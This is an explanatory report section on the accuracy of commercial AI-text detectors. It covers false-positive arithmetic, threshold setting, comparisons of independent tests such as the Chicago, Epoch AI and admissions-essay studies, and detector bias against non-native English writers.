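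If 1,000 honest students each write 40 essays, a tool with a 1% false positive rate will produce about 400 false flags. If these fall at random, about 330 students will get at least one, and most of those will get only one. If the tool instead flags 20% of the essays by 50 particular students and none by anyone else, the average rate is still 1%, but those 50 students get about eight false flags each. A disciplinary board that assumed independence would calculate that an honest student had less than one chance in 100 million of getting eight flags, and would treat the repetition as near-proof of guilt.

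How much false flags cluster on the same people depends on the detector. The admissions data allow a check because each applicant wrote five essays. In 2022, Pangram 3.1 labeled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed". The formula predicts that 13.2% of applicants would have at least one such essay, and the actual figure was 11.9%. For GPTZero's loosest rule in 2020, the formula predicts 6.8% and the actual figure was 6.4%. In both cases, the false flags clustered only slightly.

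Older methods are probably worse in this respect. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same human-written academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. The highest rates came from detectors that rely on token statistics, which often mistake the predictable wording of non-native academic writers for AI text. If such a detector wrongly flags a writer once, it will probably do so again. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false flags from Pangram's open model (a smaller detector that anyone can download) also clustered within websites, probably because of the sites' page templates.

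### When two detectors agree

A second detector could remove most of the wrong flags if its errors were independent of the first's. Two tools that each wrongly flag 1% of human essays would then both flag only 1 in 10,000. In the table's second row, 98 of the 268 flags are wrong. Running those 268 essays through a second tool with the same error rates would leave about 145 right flags and one wrong one.

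But suppose the two tools learned from similar data, and the second also flags 30% of the human essays that the first wrongly flagged. Then 29 wrong flags remain, and about one in six of the essays that both tools flag was written by a human. Calculating this requires the second tool's false-positive rate on human essays that the first has already flagged, which vendors have little reason to measure. The second tool's usual false-positive rate of 1% can't be used instead.

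Some early detectors made many of the same errors. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have had at most three in common.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* shows the overlap under more controlled conditions. The researchers trained 23 detectors, one per language model, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. If the errors had been independent, about 21% of the human abstracts would have been flagged by at least one detector. The actual share was 11.9%, because the detectors often made the same mistakes. That is still far above 1%, so a journal that acts on a flag from any of several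 tools will accuse many more honest authors than one that relies on a single tool.

Agreement between detectors that work differently can be much better evidence. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared Pangram's open model, a trained classifier, with a version of Binoculars, which relies on perplexity. Both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so their errors were practically unrelated, at least on human text.

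The study also ran Pangram 4, the company's commercial model, on AI-written text. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Pangram's open model had missed, but only 4% of those that the open model had caught. A "human" verdict from a second product by the same vendor is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The study left Pangram 4 out of its estimates because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

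Requiring detectors to agree also means missing more AI content. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested this on images. When a flag from any one of three detectors was enough, 20.7% of the real images were flagged; when two had to agree, 1.7% were. But in a smaller test, the two least similar detectors agreed on only 15 of 200 AI images.

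A teacher's suspicion can act as a second detector, but it has the same problem. If stiff, formulaic prose made the teacher suspicious and also caused the software to flag the essay, both are reacting to the same feature of the writing.

### What a test with no errors proves

The $3/n$ rule for error-free tests comes from the accumulation formula. If a detector's true false-positive rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent human texts without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

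$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages. The upper bound on the false positive rate is therefore about 0.6%, which is 60 times Pangram's headline rate of 1 in 10,000. The result is consistent with Pangram's claim, but the sample is far too small to confirm it.

Even the 0.6% bound is optimistic, because the test used five passages from each of 99 authors, and Epoch AI notes that the passages are not fully independent. If a detector tends to get all of one author's passages right or all of them wrong, the test gives little more information than 99 independent passages would, and the bound is closer to 3%.

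Researchers sometimes overlook this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, found no errors, and reported a "zero false positive rate". Masrour and colleagues also report several false positive rates of zero for Pangram 3.3, including one on Liang's 91 essays. The bounds below assume that the texts are independent.

| Human texts, none flagged | Number | 95% upper bound |
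|---|---|---|
| Liang's essays, Pangram 3.3 | 91 | 3.2% |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and GPTZero | 200 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI, Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero | 495 | 0.6% |
| Speeches, Pangram 3.3 | 1,058 | 0.28% |
| Movie scripts, Pangram 3.3 | 9,989 | 0.03% |
| Needed to confirm 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 0.01% |

One error in the test raises the number of texts needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. Supporting Pangram's newer claim of one mistake per 24,000 documents would take about 72,000 texts with no errors. Vendors have collections of roughly that size. Pangram 3.3's English academic set has 62,971 texts, on which the company reports a false-positive rate of 0.02%, twice its headline figure.

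Outside tests are usually smaller. *Large Language Model Turnover* reports one error in 5,000 abstracts with Pangram 3.3.2, with a 95% interval of 0.0005% to 0.11%. The true rate on such abstracts could be far lower than 1 in 10,000 or about eleven times as high.

### The 1,485 assessments at Washington State

Many universities have multiplied a false-positive rate by a number of papers to estimate how many students a detector would wrongly accuse. The best-known recent figure comes from Washington State University's announcement that it had cancelled Turnitin's AI detector. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, vice provost Bill Davis (2026) writes that the university used Turnitin to analyse 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. "Even if the false positive rate is 1%", he writes, about 1,485 assessments "were likely flagged" as AI-generated when they were not.

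The figure of 1,485 wrong flags is an estimate, 1% of 148,547 assessments, though people often repeat it as a count of students' papers. The estimate assumes that humans wrote every assessment. If AI had written 20% of them, the same rate would give 1,188 wrong flags.

The 1% is uncertain too. Davis gives Turnitin's claimed rate as 1–2%, while Turnitin claims less than 1% for documents it scores above 20%. The estimate of 1,485 wrong flags would halve if the true rate were 0.5% and double if it were 2%. The memo also doesn't give the total number of flags, so readers can't tell what share was wrong. If Turnitin flagged the university's papers as often as it flagged papers generally in spring 2023, there were about 14,000 flags, and 1,485 would be roughly a tenth of them.

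The estimate is still reasonable. A university about to check 150,000 papers should expect roughly a thousand false flags at that rate, and planning for them is sensible. Vanderbilt did a similar calculation in 2023, according to Bloomberg, and concluded that Turnitin would have wrongly flagged hundreds of papers in a year. *Accused* (2023) used Copyleaks' claimed rate of 0.02% to estimate that 80 students would be falsely accused at a university where 20,000 students each submit 20 assignments a year. That figure actually counts false flags, so the number of students would be lower if some were flagged more than once.

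To get an actual count, Washington State would have had to investigate a random sample of the flagged papers, using evidence other than the detector.

### Fixing the false-positive rate first

A buyer can also start with the number of false flags it will accept and set the detector's threshold to match. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the University of Chicago study behind the benchmark that GPTZero advertises, calls this limit a policy cap. A buyer that holds every detector to the same maximum false-positive rate can compare how much AI text each one misses.

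The cap can be applied to different tools even though their scores aren't comparable. On Amazon reviews, the threshold that best separated human from AI text in the study was 0.875 for GPTZero, 0.35 for Originality.ai and 0.008 for Pangram. A university that told its departments to "act on scores above 0.8" would be applying a different standard with each product, whereas a cap of 0.5% means the same for all of them.

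The formulas above can help a university choose a cap on the false-positive rate. If it wants 95% of flags to be right and the tool detects 85% of AI essays, the false-positive rate can be as high as 1.1% when AI wrote 20% of the essays, but only 0.09% when AI wrote 2%. If instead it wants an honest student to have no more than a 1% chance of a false flag over 40 essays, the cap must be about 0.025%, assuming that false flags are independent across essays. A university that doesn't know its base rate should assume a low one, since guessing too high would loosen the cap and lead to more false accusations.

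Setting the threshold then takes five steps:

1. Collect human-written texts of the kind the tool will check, preferably from before ChatGPT.
2. Run them through the detector and sort them by score.
3. Set the threshold so that the share of texts above it is no higher than the cap.
4. Confirm the false-positive rate on human texts by other writers, then measure the detection rate on AI texts.
5. Repeat all of this when the vendor updates the detector.

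The choice of texts in the first step matters a great deal. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set the threshold of Pangram's open model to give 1% false positives on a standard English benchmark. On real web pages from before 2022, the false positive rate was 4.5% for pages only in English and 28.5% for bilingual ones. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh, instead set thresholds on human Kazakh texts, again at 1%. The detectors then wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of texts by new writers, but they also missed much of the AI text.

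A strict cap on false positives can make a detector miss a lot of AI text. When *SnapJudge* reset Pangram 4's threshold to allow 0.1% false positives on 3,000 human passages of mathematical writing, the detection rate was 65.6%. That tradeoff may still be worthwhile when flags are used to accuse individuals. If AI wrote 2% of the texts, 93% of the flags would be right, compared with 63% for the tool in the table that catches 85% of AI text but has a 1% false positive rate.

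A small sample also can't verify a strict cap. Jabarian and Imas report results for caps as low as 0.01%, but they tested 1,992 human passages, so a single error is a rate of 0.05%. Meeting the 0.01% cap therefore means making no errors, which puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on the true error rate. To verify a cap of 0.09%, a university would need to test about 3,300 human essays without wrongly flagging any, and for 0.025% it would need about 12,000.

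Some vendors don't let customers change the threshold, but the university can often set a second one because tools such as Turnitin report a percentage for each document. For example, if 1% of its old student essays score above 40%, the university can tell instructors to ignore lower scores.

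## Comparing text detectors by independent tests

Independent testers of text detectors disagree almost as much as the vendors do. Some found error rates close to zero, while others concluded that no detector is reliable enough to support an accusation. Most of the disagreement arises because they tested different products and versions on different texts, and counted different things as errors.

### Early tests

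*Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) evaluated 14 detectors, including Turnitin and GPTZero, on 54 documents. Turnitin did best, but no tool reached 80% accuracy. Most errors were AI texts classified as human-written.

A year later, Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a public benchmark with over six million texts by 11 language models in eight kinds of writing. They compared 12 detectors, setting each to a false-positive rate of 5%. The detectors did much worse on text from unfamiliar language models and on text altered to escape detection. A false-positive rate of 5% is far too high for a university.

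Neither test is strong evidence about the tools on sale now. Vendors have retrained or replaced their detectors many times since, and the language models in both tests are obsolete. Fifty-four documents are also far too few to measure the false-positive rates that vendors now claim. Jabarian and Imas, whose University of Chicago study is the best-known recent comparison, complain that earlier independent tests covered tools built on outdated techniques.

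### The Chicago study

Jabarian and Imas published their results in August 2025. Their 1,992 human passages all date from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Each of four language models wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length, for a total of 7,968 AI texts. They tested Pangram (the May 2025 version), GPTZero, Originality.ai's Turbo model, and a free OpenAI classifier from the GPT-2 era.

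The table shows the errors when each tool flagged every text that scored 0.5 or more.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 texts missed | Claude Opus 4 texts missed | Claude Sonnet 4 texts missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
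| Free GPT-2 classifier | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The free classifier caught nearly all the AI text only because it flagged nearly everything as AI. Pangram flagged no human passages, while GPTZero flagged about 14. But GPTZero missed slightly less AI text, an average of 1.4% compared with Pangram's 1.9%. GPTZero's complaint that the researchers read the wrong output field seems justified, since the study's appendix lists an average probability.

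Originality.ai missed over a third of the Claude Opus 4 texts, yet it was very good at telling them from human writing. On novels, which made up half the sample, a randomly chosen Opus 4 passage scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 99.99% of the time, though many of the Opus 4 scores were still below 0.5.

Jabarian and Imas therefore get a very different result when they fit the threshold to the data. For each tool and kind of text, they looked for the threshold $t$ with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate:

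$$J(t) = d(t) - f(t)$$

For Originality.ai on novels, the threshold was 0.0032, at which the tool missed only 0.2% of the Opus 4 passages. No customer would have guessed that a score that low should count as a flag. Finding the threshold requires texts whose authorship is already known, and testing the tool on those same texts overstates its accuracy. The results at a threshold of 0.5 are closer to what a customer would have got, but not identical, because Jabarian and Imas note that the vendors' programming interfaces didn't disclose the thresholds used for the vendors' own labels.

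GPTZero's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so when the researchers capped false positives at 0.5%, no usable threshold remained and GPTZero missed all the AI text.

### Short texts, rewritten texts and prices

The fitted thresholds do allow a comparison between kinds of text. These are the false-positive rates, from the shortest kind to the longest:

| Human texts | Average length in words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
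|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

All three tools did worst on reviews, where they also missed the most AI text, up to 7% for GPTZero, 4.5% for Originality.ai and 2% for Pangram, depending on the language model. Jabarian and Imas attribute this to the reviews' length, which is plausible because a short text gives a detector less evidence. But the short texts in this study are all reviews and the long ones are all novels or résumés, so the kind of writing could explain part of the difference.

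Passages under 50 words were even harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of them and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the kind of text. Originality.ai returned an error for some, so the researchers left it out. The highest miss rates, 44% for GPTZero and 22% for Pangram on news written by Claude Opus 4, appear to represent only four and two passages out of nine. In the larger groups, GPTZero missed up to 20% and Pangram up to 7%.

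The tools differed most on AI text that a commercial humanizer had rewritten. Pangram missed 0% to 5% of it, Originality.ai 2% to 21%, and GPTZero 26% to 77%. GPTZero now trains its detector on the output of humanizers, so its 2025 figures may no longer hold. Pangram's figures may not hold against newer humanizers either.

The more expensive detectors did not give better results. In 2025, checking 10,000 passages as long as the novel excerpts cost about $520 with Pangram, $940 with Originality.ai and $1,300 with GPTZero.

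### How hard was the Chicago test?

The human-written half of the test was probably easier to classify than its size suggests. Half of that text came from English novels published before 2000, which read very little like a chatbot's prose. Jabarian and Imas mention in a note on the novels' odd readability scores that some of the excerpts contained no full stops. A detector could classify such passages correctly without recognising anything about human style.

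The AI half was easy too, because the language models wrote from a simple prompt with a topic and a target length. One of the short AI-generated examples in the appendix is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write jokes about people with dwarfism, which any detector should catch.

The human texts also came from well-known public datasets, including Amazon and Yelp reviews, which vendors may have used for training. Pangram's 2024 training data included restaurant reviews. If some of the test passages were in that data, the test would understate Pangram's false-positive rate on new text.

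None of this makes the ranking wrong, and the study tested all three commercial tools on the same texts. But it included no student essays, so a university can't assume its own error rate would be the same.

### Epoch AI's test

In June 2026, Epoch AI ran a test with a much harder set of AI-written passages. The 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from the blogs, published fiction and scientific papers of 99 authors. Three newer language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote two passages per author, one imitating the author's style and one from a plain prompt on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Epoch AI removed titles and headings, which might have given the detectors an easy clue, and used each tool's own verdict at its default setting.

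| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero (May 2026 model) | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Fiction only, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blogs only, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Scientific writing only, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

These figures count a "mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss.

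Pangram's lead over GPTZero disappears here. The two differ by two passages out of 297, and by one passage in scientific writing, both well within chance. Originality.ai differs from them by more, especially on blogs.

The kind of writing mattered more than the choice of tool. Pangram missed 1% of imitated fiction and 25% of imitated science. It missed nearly half of the scientific passages by Gemini (16 of 33), which make up over half of its 30 misses. Each combination of genre and model had only 33 passages, so the exact percentages could easily change by ten points or more if the test were repeated. The weakness on science is less likely to be chance, because it appears in all three products and fits the high miss rates on AI-rewritten abstracts described earlier. One possible reason is that human scientific prose is formulaic, so a detector tuned to avoid flagging it has to miss more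 AI-written science.

Journal editors can therefore expect these tools to catch manuscripts generated with a plain prompt, but to miss many of those whose authors put in more effort.

As in the Chicago study, the detectors' training data may have included the human texts. Epoch AI chose well-known writers whose work was available online before 2022, and vendors collect such work as examples of human writing.

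### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Application essays avoid that problem because universities don't publish them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a September 2026 study by Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words, which gave about 37,000 essays to run through the detectors.

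Essays from 2020 to 2022 can be used to test for false positives. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, one day before that year's application deadline, so nearly every flag on these essays should be wrong. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay after the researchers removed headings and essay prompts, which changed some verdicts. The 2025 column is for comparison, and nobody knows how many of its flags are right.

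| Tool and rule | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.1, "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram 3.1, "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% | 63.0% |
| GPTZero 3.9, "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero 3.9, "AI", any confidence | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 60.0% |
| GPTZero 3.9, "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 71.5% |
| GPTZero 3.9, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 75.6% |

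Under the strictest rules, Pangram wrongly flagged an average of 0.3% of applicants over the three years, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8%. The rates per essay were lower, at most 0.1% for Pangram and 0.3% for GPTZero in any year.

Isley and colleagues chose these two rules for their main analysis because no others had an average rate below 1%. An admissions office that also acted on Pangram's "mixed" verdicts would have wrongly suspected about one applicant in twelve.

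Under every rule, the false-positive rate was highest in 2022. Chance may explain some of this. But language models and AI writing aids existed before ChatGPT, and if a few applicants used them, some of the flags counted here as errors were correct. The true false-positive rates would then be a little lower than those in the table.

GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, and they thank Alex Adam, who works on its detector, for helpful conversations. These ties are unlikely to have changed the main result, since the essays came from the university, the year of each application is on record, and Pangram had the lower false positive rate. They may have influenced the decision to use GPTZero for the headline figures. With Pangram, the share of 2025 applicants who submitted at least one AI-written essay would have been 46% instead of 56%.

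False positives are much too rare to explain that gap of ten percentage points, so either Pangram missed AI essays that GPTZero caught, or the two companies define "AI" differently. GPTZero's "AI" label includes human drafts that AI has rewritten, and Pangram may have labelled some of those "mixed". The researchers didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right or calculate a miss rate for either tool.

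For comparison with the software, five admissions officers read 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero, and rated how likely each was to be AI. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave almost every essay the same rating. Because GPTZero supplied the labels, this result strictly measures how closely the officers agreed with GPTZero. Still, an admissions office that replaced its detector with its readers' instincts would probably make more mistakes.

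### Less favourable results

Hadra and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* in February 2026. They tested Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts: student essays in English as a foreign language, professional human writing, AI text, and human-AI hybrids. Turnitin was right in 61% of cases and Originality.ai in 69%. They consider neither tool reliable enough to be the only basis for a misconduct decision.

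Those percentages depend heavily on how the study scored the hybrids. It sorted the texts into "human", "hybrid" and "AI" by the percentage of AI content that each tool reported, and counted any wrong label as an error. Turnitin classified 31% of the hybrids correctly and Originality.ai only 2%. If there were 48 texts of each kind, which fits these percentages, Turnitin got 15 hybrids right and Originality.ai got 1. A tool that labelled every purely human and purely AI text correctly but failed on all hybrids would have scored 75%.

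Leaving out the hybrids, Originality.ai was right on about 131 of 144 texts, or 91%, and Turnitin on about 102, or 71%. The published averages also allow a rough split of the rest:

| | Originality.ai | Turnitin |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts labelled "human" | about 96% | about 91% |
| AI texts labelled "AI" | about 82% | about 31% |
| Hybrids labelled "hybrid" | 2% | 31% |

The first two rows are estimates from rounded figures and could be off by a few points. They suggest that Turnitin scored poorly mostly because it gave some AI texts too low a percentage. Some of these probably landed in the "hybrid" class, so an instructor would still have seen a flag. Turnitin also failed to classify roughly 9% of human texts as "human", which is more worrying for students, though that is only about nine of 96 texts.

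A second small test of Turnitin found no such errors. In the Times Higher Education article *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Luckhurst (2026) describes how the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through it, some written by people, some by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and some by both. According to the article, Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays, but its percentages were less accurate, tending to overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. They are therefore a poor basis for an instructor to treat 20% and 60% as different degrees of offence.

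Even if all 81 essays had been human, finding no false flags would only rule out false-flag rates above about 3.6%. The two studies may also have used different thresholds for "human", or the foreign-language essays may have been harder for the tool, but the studies are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

*Trusting AI to detect AI* (*Computers and Education*, 2026) reports the worst figure, with up to 88% of AI text escaping detection after changes meant to hide it. This is a worst case and covers only misses, so it doesn't show how often a flag is wrong. It does give a university good reason not to treat an unflagged essay as proof of honest work.

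### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between studies arises because they tested different products. In the Chicago study, the free GPT-2 classifier flagged 95% of human passages as AI-generated, while Pangram flagged none. A review that averages over many tools, or tests only free ones, will reach a conclusion that applies to none of the leading products.

Versions of the same detector can differ almost as much. In the Chicago study, Originality.ai's Turbo model seldom flagged human text and missed up to 37% of AI text at a threshold of 0.5. In Epoch AI's test, a later version of Turbo missed 1 of 297 AI passages written from plain prompts but flagged 19 of 495 human ones. These results would fit with the company having made its detector flag text more readily. But the two tests also used different texts and language models, and Epoch AI relied on the tool's own verdict, so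 the differences can't all be attributed to the new version.

Results on fiction show how the choice of texts can affect a detector's measured error rate. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 10% of the fiction passages, which accounted for 16 of its 19 false flags. In the Chicago test, it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of novel excerpts, even with a threshold as low as 0.0032. Epoch AI used published short fiction from the web, while the Chicago novels were mostly much older. Epoch AI's result is therefore more relevant to a publisher of new short stories.

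The tools in the Chicago study did better on long texts, but Hadra and colleagues found that Turnitin and Originality.ai did significantly worse on them, perhaps because longer hybrid texts were harder to classify correctly. Both tools were also less accurate on science than on the humanities, which agrees with Epoch AI's findings.

The scoring rule can affect results more than any of these differences. Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags raised Pangram's false-positive rate per applicant from 0.3% to between 6% and 12%, a bigger change than any gap between Pangram and GPTZero in these tests. Scoring with Hadra and colleagues' three classes lowered Originality.ai's accuracy from about 91% to 69%. The first thing to check in a claim that a detector is "69% accurate" or "near perfect" is how the test handled texts that were part human and part AI.

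Across these tests, recent versions of Pangram and GPTZero rarely flag ordinary human prose of a few hundred words as "AI", and they catch most text that a language model wrote from a plain prompt. They are much less reliable on very short texts, scientific writing and work that people and AI wrote together. The last kind is probably the most common in universities.

### Turnitin and the limits of outside testing

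Turnitin supplies more universities than any other vendor, but the Chicago, Epoch AI and admissions studies did not include it. Independent tests of Turnitin from 2026 mostly used small samples, like the 81 and 192 texts above.

The main obstacle to independent testing is access. To score thousands of texts, researchers need a programming interface that accepts them automatically. *Characterizing the Increase in Artificial Intelligence Content Detection in Oncology Scientific Abstracts* included only detectors with a public interface and no prohibitive limit on volume, which left GPTZero, Originality.ai and Sapling. Epoch AI also used programming interfaces for Pangram and GPTZero, and a bulk upload page for Originality.ai. Turnitin sells to institutions and offers no individual licence, according to Fritz AI's *Turnitin Review 2026*, so a researcher usually has to work through a university's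 account.

Published comparisons favour products that are easy to test. Pangram and GPTZero have gained much credibility from such tests, and they deserve some of it, because a vendor that lets outsiders run thousands of texts takes a risk. But neither Pangram's results nor Turnitin's absence from the comparisons shows how good Turnitin's detector is.

Turnitin's own tests are far larger than any independent test of its detector. The company checks its model on old academic papers before each update, and it has published an evaluation with up to 2,000 texts in each of four groups, divided by length and by whether the writer's first language was English. But most of the second-language texts were short school-level writing tasks, because Turnitin could not find a comparable public collection of full-length university work.

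Outsiders have even less evidence about how often detectors miss AI text. *Reimagining pharmacology education*, a review of teaching in that field, reports that Turnitin claimed at launch to detect 97% of AI text. Hadra and colleagues' figures suggest a far lower rate on their material, but they used about 48 AI texts and a strict definition of success, so their figures don't provide a reliable alternative to Turnitin's.

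A university with a Turnitin licence could run a few thousand of its old essays through the detector to measure the false-positive rate independently, on a larger sample than any test discussed here.

The tests would soon need repeating. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre warns that detectors' accuracy changes as new language models replace old ones, often in much less than a semester. Pangram has already replaced the versions tested by Epoch AI and in the admissions study. Jabarian and Imas want regular public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks, so that users can reset their thresholds before errors or evasion spread.

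## Finding which writers and texts are wrongly flagged

The false-positive rates in those tests are averages, and a low average can hide a high rate for one group of writers or one kind of text. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the honest writers, the average is

$$f = s f_g + (1-s) f_o$$

where $f_g$ is the group's false-positive rate and $f_o$ is everyone else's.

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 15% of honest essays by a group that makes up 5% of students, and 0.26% of honest essays by everyone else. Its average false-positive rate is 1%. If AI wrote 10% of each group's essays and the tool catches 85% of those, 39% of the flags on the smaller group's essays are correct, compared with 97% of the flags on other students' essays.

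The formula also shows that a low average is good evidence that a large group's rate is low, but almost no evidence that a small group's is. Since $f_o$ can't fall below zero, $f_g$ is at most $f/s$. With an average of 1%, a group that makes up a fifth of the writers can have a rate of at most 5%, but a group that makes up 3% could have a rate of 33%.

### The 2023 study of non-native English writers

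The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays but only 5.1% of the eighth-graders' essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (98%) were each flagged by at least one detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, wrongly attributes that figure to a single detector.

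Liang and colleagues proposed that predictable word choice caused the false flags. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which lowers perplexity, and the essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. False flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and rose when they had it simplify the American essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's thesis, reproduces both results. The detectors therefore flagged the TOEFL students' own essays more often than the versions that AI had rewritten.

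The two groups of writers differed in age, country and task as well as language, so the raw gap could have several causes. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it changed the wording of the same essays. But it only shows how detectors worked in early 2023, when at least one of them, GPTZero, still relied on perplexity.

The same mechanism should affect any formulaic writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites two other studies from 2023. One found that literature reviews were particularly likely to be wrongly flagged, and the other found false-positive rates of up to 8% for some types of medical informatics journal.

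Many people still quote the 61% figure as if it described current products. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) uses it to argue that British universities are now misjudging their international students. Do, who runs an education technology company, also cites a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine assignments, which is compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 1.9%.

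### What later tests found

Newer detectors do much better on the same 91 essays, though not all do well. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of them. But the essays have been public since 2023, so a vendor could have trained or tuned its detector on them.

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) tested another commercial detector, Plagramme, which wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Plagramme scores each sentence, and the researchers averaged those scores, so a customer might have seen somewhat different verdicts. Even so, that error rate is too high for any university to accept. Predictable wording doesn't seem to be the reason this time, because Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to the essays' perplexity.

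The researchers focused mainly on Czech, where they found no consistent bias. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2 of 100 essays by non-native writers and 1 of 100 by native schoolchildren. The non-native Czech essays were less predictable than the children's, with a typical perplexity of about 32 compared with 24. In English, the TOEFL essays were more predictable than the Americans' essays, at about 12 compared with 20. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity but grammatical mistakes raise it, and Czech's many word endings give writers more chances to make mistakes. A finding about learners of English therefore can't be assumed to hold for learners of another language.

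*Style as a Confound* isolates the effect of wording more cleanly than a comparison between groups can, because it tests 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors before and after a professional editor corrected the English. The author and content stayed the same, but editing affected detectors differently. On texts from before ChatGPT, it cut the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. (A second table in the paper gives these shifts different sizes but the same directions.) An author who pays for editing to avoid a false flag may therefore make one more likely, depending on the detector.

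All 13 detectors in that study were free research tools, and the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven. One author works for the company that did the editing. The study also included no native authors for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native authors fare worse.

### The admissions essays

The best evidence on current commercial tools is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which tested GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. The researchers found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had taken the English tests TOEFL or IELTS. They report this in a footnote and give no rates by group.

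The published totals allow a rough check. About 21% of all applicants submitted a language-test score. The standard errors in the paper imply that about 3,800 people applied in the three years before ChatGPT, so roughly 800 of them were test takers if the share was the same in those years. GPTZero's strictest rule wrongly flagged at least one of five essays for about 30 of the 3,800. Even if all 30 were test takers, that would be under 4% of the group.

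That rules out anything like the 2023 gap for these versions and these essays, but there could still be a smaller one, since 30 flags are too few to show reliably whether one group's rate is, say, one and a half times another's. The essays also came from applicants to a competitive American master's programme, who probably wrote better English than many first-year students.

In the same study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones in 2025. The older essays suggest that most of this gap reflects how often each group used AI, but an admissions office with only the 2025 figures might well suspect that the detector was biased.

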